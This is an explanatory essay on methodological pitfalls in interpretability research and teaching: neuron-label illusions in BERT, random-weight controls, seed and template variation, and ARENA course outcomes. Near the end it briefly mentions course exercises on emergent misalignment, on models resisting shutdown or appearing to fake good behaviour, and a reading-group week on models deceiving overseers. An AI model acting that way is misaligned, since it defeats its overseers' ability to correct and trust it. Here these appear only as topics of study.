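A well-documented case involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of individual neurons, by which they meant the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at a marker before the sentence. They took the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for a common pattern. The answer for neuron 221 depended on where the sentences came from:

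| Source | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | describe someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

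Bolukbasi and colleagues also included two controls. Their annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the strongest for some direction or a random selection:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The last row shows that the annotators weren't simply imagining patterns. The middle row shows that a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special, because a random direction produces one just as often. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern, so a student working without a second annotator would see a pattern in about a third of all random sets.

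Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever that direction represents in other regions.

Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs had such a trend. About 6% had the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, which is about twice the share expected by chance. A student who looks at only one dataset can't tell which trends appear in both.

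Their main advice is to test every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote a particular next token, follows this advice in part. Every set of prompts it used to interpret the neurons came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. However, the study covers only the strongest activations and leaves weaker ones for later work.

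Nanda suggests that before running anything, students spend five minutes listing ways their hypothesis could be false, then turn the list into experiments. In the write-up, he wants to see some randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones, and a clear distinction between results the student predicted and those explained afterwards.

### Leaving out random controls

The automatic tests in an exercise check the student's number against the right one, but in research there is no right number, and choosing what to compare a result with is often the hardest part of the experiment.

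The paper by Méloux and colleagues takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported that parts of the salmon's brain responded to social emotions. The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds the same thing in that network as in a trained model, the finding doesn't show what the model learned from training.

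Their main example is a probe for sentiment. They took 1,000 texts from film reviews, averaged BERT's activations over each text, and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. A student could easily stop there and conclude that BERT represents sentiment throughout the network.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

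p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

Suppose, with invented numbers, a layer of the real BERT scores 78% and 12 of the 100 random copies score at least as high. Then p = (12 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.13. The usual standard requires p to be below 0.05, so at most four of the copies may score as high as the real model or higher.

No layer of BERT passed the test, probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, and averaging the vectors over a review preserves some information about which words occurred. The probe can learn by itself that "awful" counts against a film and "superb" in its favour. The student's result therefore mostly reflected the reviews and the probe.

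The control overturns the original conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. BERT may well represent sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in the later layers. A better test would use reviews in which the words alone give the wrong answer, such as "I expected it to be awful, and it wasn't".

In two other experiments, part of the finding held up. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on random copies, but only in the middle layers. The third experiment repeated an earlier study that read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model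 and the random copies differed by about 25 standard deviations, but most of the recoverable location information was already in the embeddings.

As these examples show, the right control depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe has learned a pattern that holds for new examples | shuffle the labels |
| Training put the information into the network | randomise all the weights |
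| The layers add something to the embeddings | randomise the layers only |
| Individual neurons have meanings | rotate the activations at random |
| A steering direction works because of its meaning | use a random direction of the same length |
| Certain heads matter for a task | ablate the same number of other heads |

A control that works for one claim can be useless for another. For example, a student who tests a linear probe by rotating the activations learns nothing, because the probe can undo the rotation.

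Nanda gives an example of what happens without the control for steering directions. Researchers developed a method for making language models forget dangerous knowledge and first explained it in terms of a meaningful direction. Later work found that the method mainly disrupted the model by adding a very large vector, and that a random vector worked just as well.

Circuits also need random controls, because searching for a circuit can create the behaviour being studied. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting the right connections from a network with random weights can make it perform a task well, without any change to the remaining weights. So if an algorithm chose the parts of a small circuit for their performance, the circuit's ability to do the task is weak evidence about the original model.

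These checks take little compute on small models. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05, and none of the copies needs training. On larger models, a student can shuffle the labels or randomise a single block. Méloux and colleagues don't ask for such tests in exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

A random control is different from a *baseline*, the simpler method that someone would otherwise use. A probe for harmful requests can pass every test against random networks and still be pointless if a keyword filter works just as well. Nanda warns against spending days adjusting a new method and only minutes on the baseline.

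### Relying on one seed or one template

In most courses, everyone downloads the same model and runs the same prompts so that their results match the solutions. If thirty students find the same attention head, they have confirmed that the code works, but they have examined only one network.

If a property appears in all of n independently trained networks, a student can be 95% confident that it appears in at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of such networks. This lower bound is 5% for one network, 55% for five and 74% for ten, so even after ten matching runs, about a quarter of such networks could lack the property.

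Toy networks train in minutes, which makes it easy to break the habit of studying only one training run. A teacher can have each group train a network on modular addition with a different random seed, then ask the class which findings they share. The groups should find that all the networks use sine and cosine waves, but at different frequencies. For language models, students can use the PolyPythias runs to make the same comparison across seeds.

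Prompt templates can make a result look more precise than it is. A student who generates 10,000 sentences from 15 templates will get a very small margin of error, but extra names don't test new sentence structures. Students can get a more realistic margin by repeatedly sampling whole templates with replacement and measuring how much the result varies between samples. This takes little compute because the calculation can reuse stored activations. Students should also keep some templates aside until the explanation is finished. A student who always puts the same name first, for example, would never notice that this order affects the indirect object circuit's faithfulness score.

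### Staying with familiar models and methods

GPT-2 small loads with one line of code, and there are examples of nearly every technique applied to it. After a few weeks, a student also has working scripts and a rough idea of which heads do what. This makes GPT-2 small the easy choice for a project, even when the question needs a model that can follow instructions or write out its reasoning.

In September 2025, Nanda listed several lines of research he thought newcomers should no longer pursue. One was analyzing toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on grokking. He thought the field had already learned that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more detailed findings would apply to real models. Another was finding the attention heads responsible for a task, because researchers who had found them often had no obvious next step. A third was making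 small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

He distinguishes studying a technique from building a project on it. For example, he still considers activation patching essential for beginners. He also tells students not to worry about what is fashionable in their first practice projects, when the purpose is to learn.

This is one experienced researcher's judgement, and he has changed his mind before. A topic can go out of fashion while good questions are still open, and a student who follows every change of direction may never learn any method well. It is safer to choose the question first, then the smallest model that clearly shows the behaviour, and to repeat the main result on at least one newer model. Advice about particular models dates quickly, and Nanda's default in September 2025 was the Qwen3 family.

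### Evidence about students

All this describes what the exercises reward. What students actually learn is harder to establish. ARENA surveys its participants before and after each round and asks them to rate themselves from 1, a complete beginner, to 10, a complete expert. ARENA ran one round in January and February 2026 with 29 people, and ARENA ran the next in May and June with 26:

| Average self-rating | January–February | May–June |
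|---|---|---|
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Interpretability as a whole | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |

These are large increases for a course with one week on interpretability, but they are increases in confidence, not demonstrated skill. Someone may feel confident because they have seen only clean circuits. The gap between the two rows suggests that participants distinguish between completing a circuit exercise and being good at interpretability.

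ARENA acknowledges that self-assessment is imperfect, and it asked participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. In the earlier round, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. In the later round, most thought their ratings had been about right. Asking this helps to detect inaccurate first ratings, but it can't detect overconfidence in the final ones.

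In the May–June round, interpretability was the most popular week, but several participants found its pace too intense, and some reported getting only about halfway through the intended material. One asked whether interpretability should take up less of the course as employers' priorities change. In the week on testing language models, some wanted clearer guidance on baselines and statistical significance, which are also the subjects students are most likely to miss in exercises with a fixed answer.

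Mentors and former participants disagree about how much of this learning carries over into research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the main obstacle for new researchers is a lack of practical research skills, and that ARENA's exercises do little to build them because they come with a single right answer and automatic tests. Its author has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA and is now a research manager at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

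A former participant replied in the comments that solving the exercises had not noticeably improved their research, and that the most valuable benefits were confidence and contacts. But an organiser of ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford, reported that its participants strongly agreed it had helped them develop technical skills, with an average score of 9.15 out of 10.

An ARENA staff member mentioned an unpublished comparison of applicants near the borderline for admission. Attending seemed to help their later careers, but he pointed out that the course's reputation could explain this as well as anything they learned there. So the career data can't settle the question about skills either.

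A teacher could directly test the skill that the self-ratings leave out by giving students ten claims about a compiled network, some true and some false, each with an attractive plot. The teacher would then compare how many false claims students accept before and after the course.

### Courses that teach students to doubt a result

Some courses already include exercises in which the obvious answer is wrong. One of ARENA's 2026 sets is about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Students receive a steering experiment that fails and have to explain what went wrong inside the model, so they can't finish by matching a published plot.

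Another set examines cases in which a model resisted being shut down or appeared to fake its good behaviour. Students vary the situation to see whether a harmless explanation, such as confusion about the instructions, fits just as well. Much of this work needs no access to the model's activations, but it still trains students to look for ordinary explanations first.

Reading can serve the same purpose. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, spends a week on what activation patching can show and another on *causal scrubbing*, a method that turns an explanation into a prediction about which activation swaps will leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Participants discuss each paper's claims and how to evaluate them. The last week covers how language models could mislead their overseers with deceptive explanations.

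Nanda's solution is to shorten the taught part. He recommends at most a month of full-time work on the basics, followed by two to four weeks of practice projects of one to five days each. After that, students work in sprints of one or two weeks and move on unless the results are promising. Short projects make it easier to abandon a bad idea, and students end each one by spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong.

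*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* applies a similar idea to the whole course. Applicants would learn the existing exercises beforehand and pass a test on them. The course would begin with an optional week on research tools, followed by four one-week projects, including one on interpretability. Participants would have to choose their own experiments and decide when a result was good enough.

ARENA's staff member thought such a programme would be valuable as a next step but a poor replacement. He said that people generally struggle to get through the material alone and that many other programmes already offer research projects. Another commenter expected participants to be out of practice with the techniques and to need narrow projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. Such projects would bring back some of the structure that the proposal would remove. ARENA has since moved a little in this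 direction by adding a hackathon to the May–June round, which gave participants a second short project besides the one in the final week.

Clean cases are also useful for reasons unrelated to admissions. A beginner who gets a strange result on a messy task can't tell whether the model is strange, the method is unsuitable or the code has a bug. On modular addition, the answer is already known, so the beginner can rule out a strange model and can usually spot a bug. Researchers testing new methods need such cases for the same reason, and they can discard the methods that later fail on larger models. The former participant's experience is a reason to doubt that clean exercises are enough, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do without them.

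Courses can therefore keep these exercises but change how they end. After students reproduce the indirect object circuit, for example, the teacher can ask them to use it to write down a prediction of the model's output for an altered sentence before they run the model on it. After training an Othello probe, students can train the same probe on a network with random weights and revise their conclusion to fit both results.
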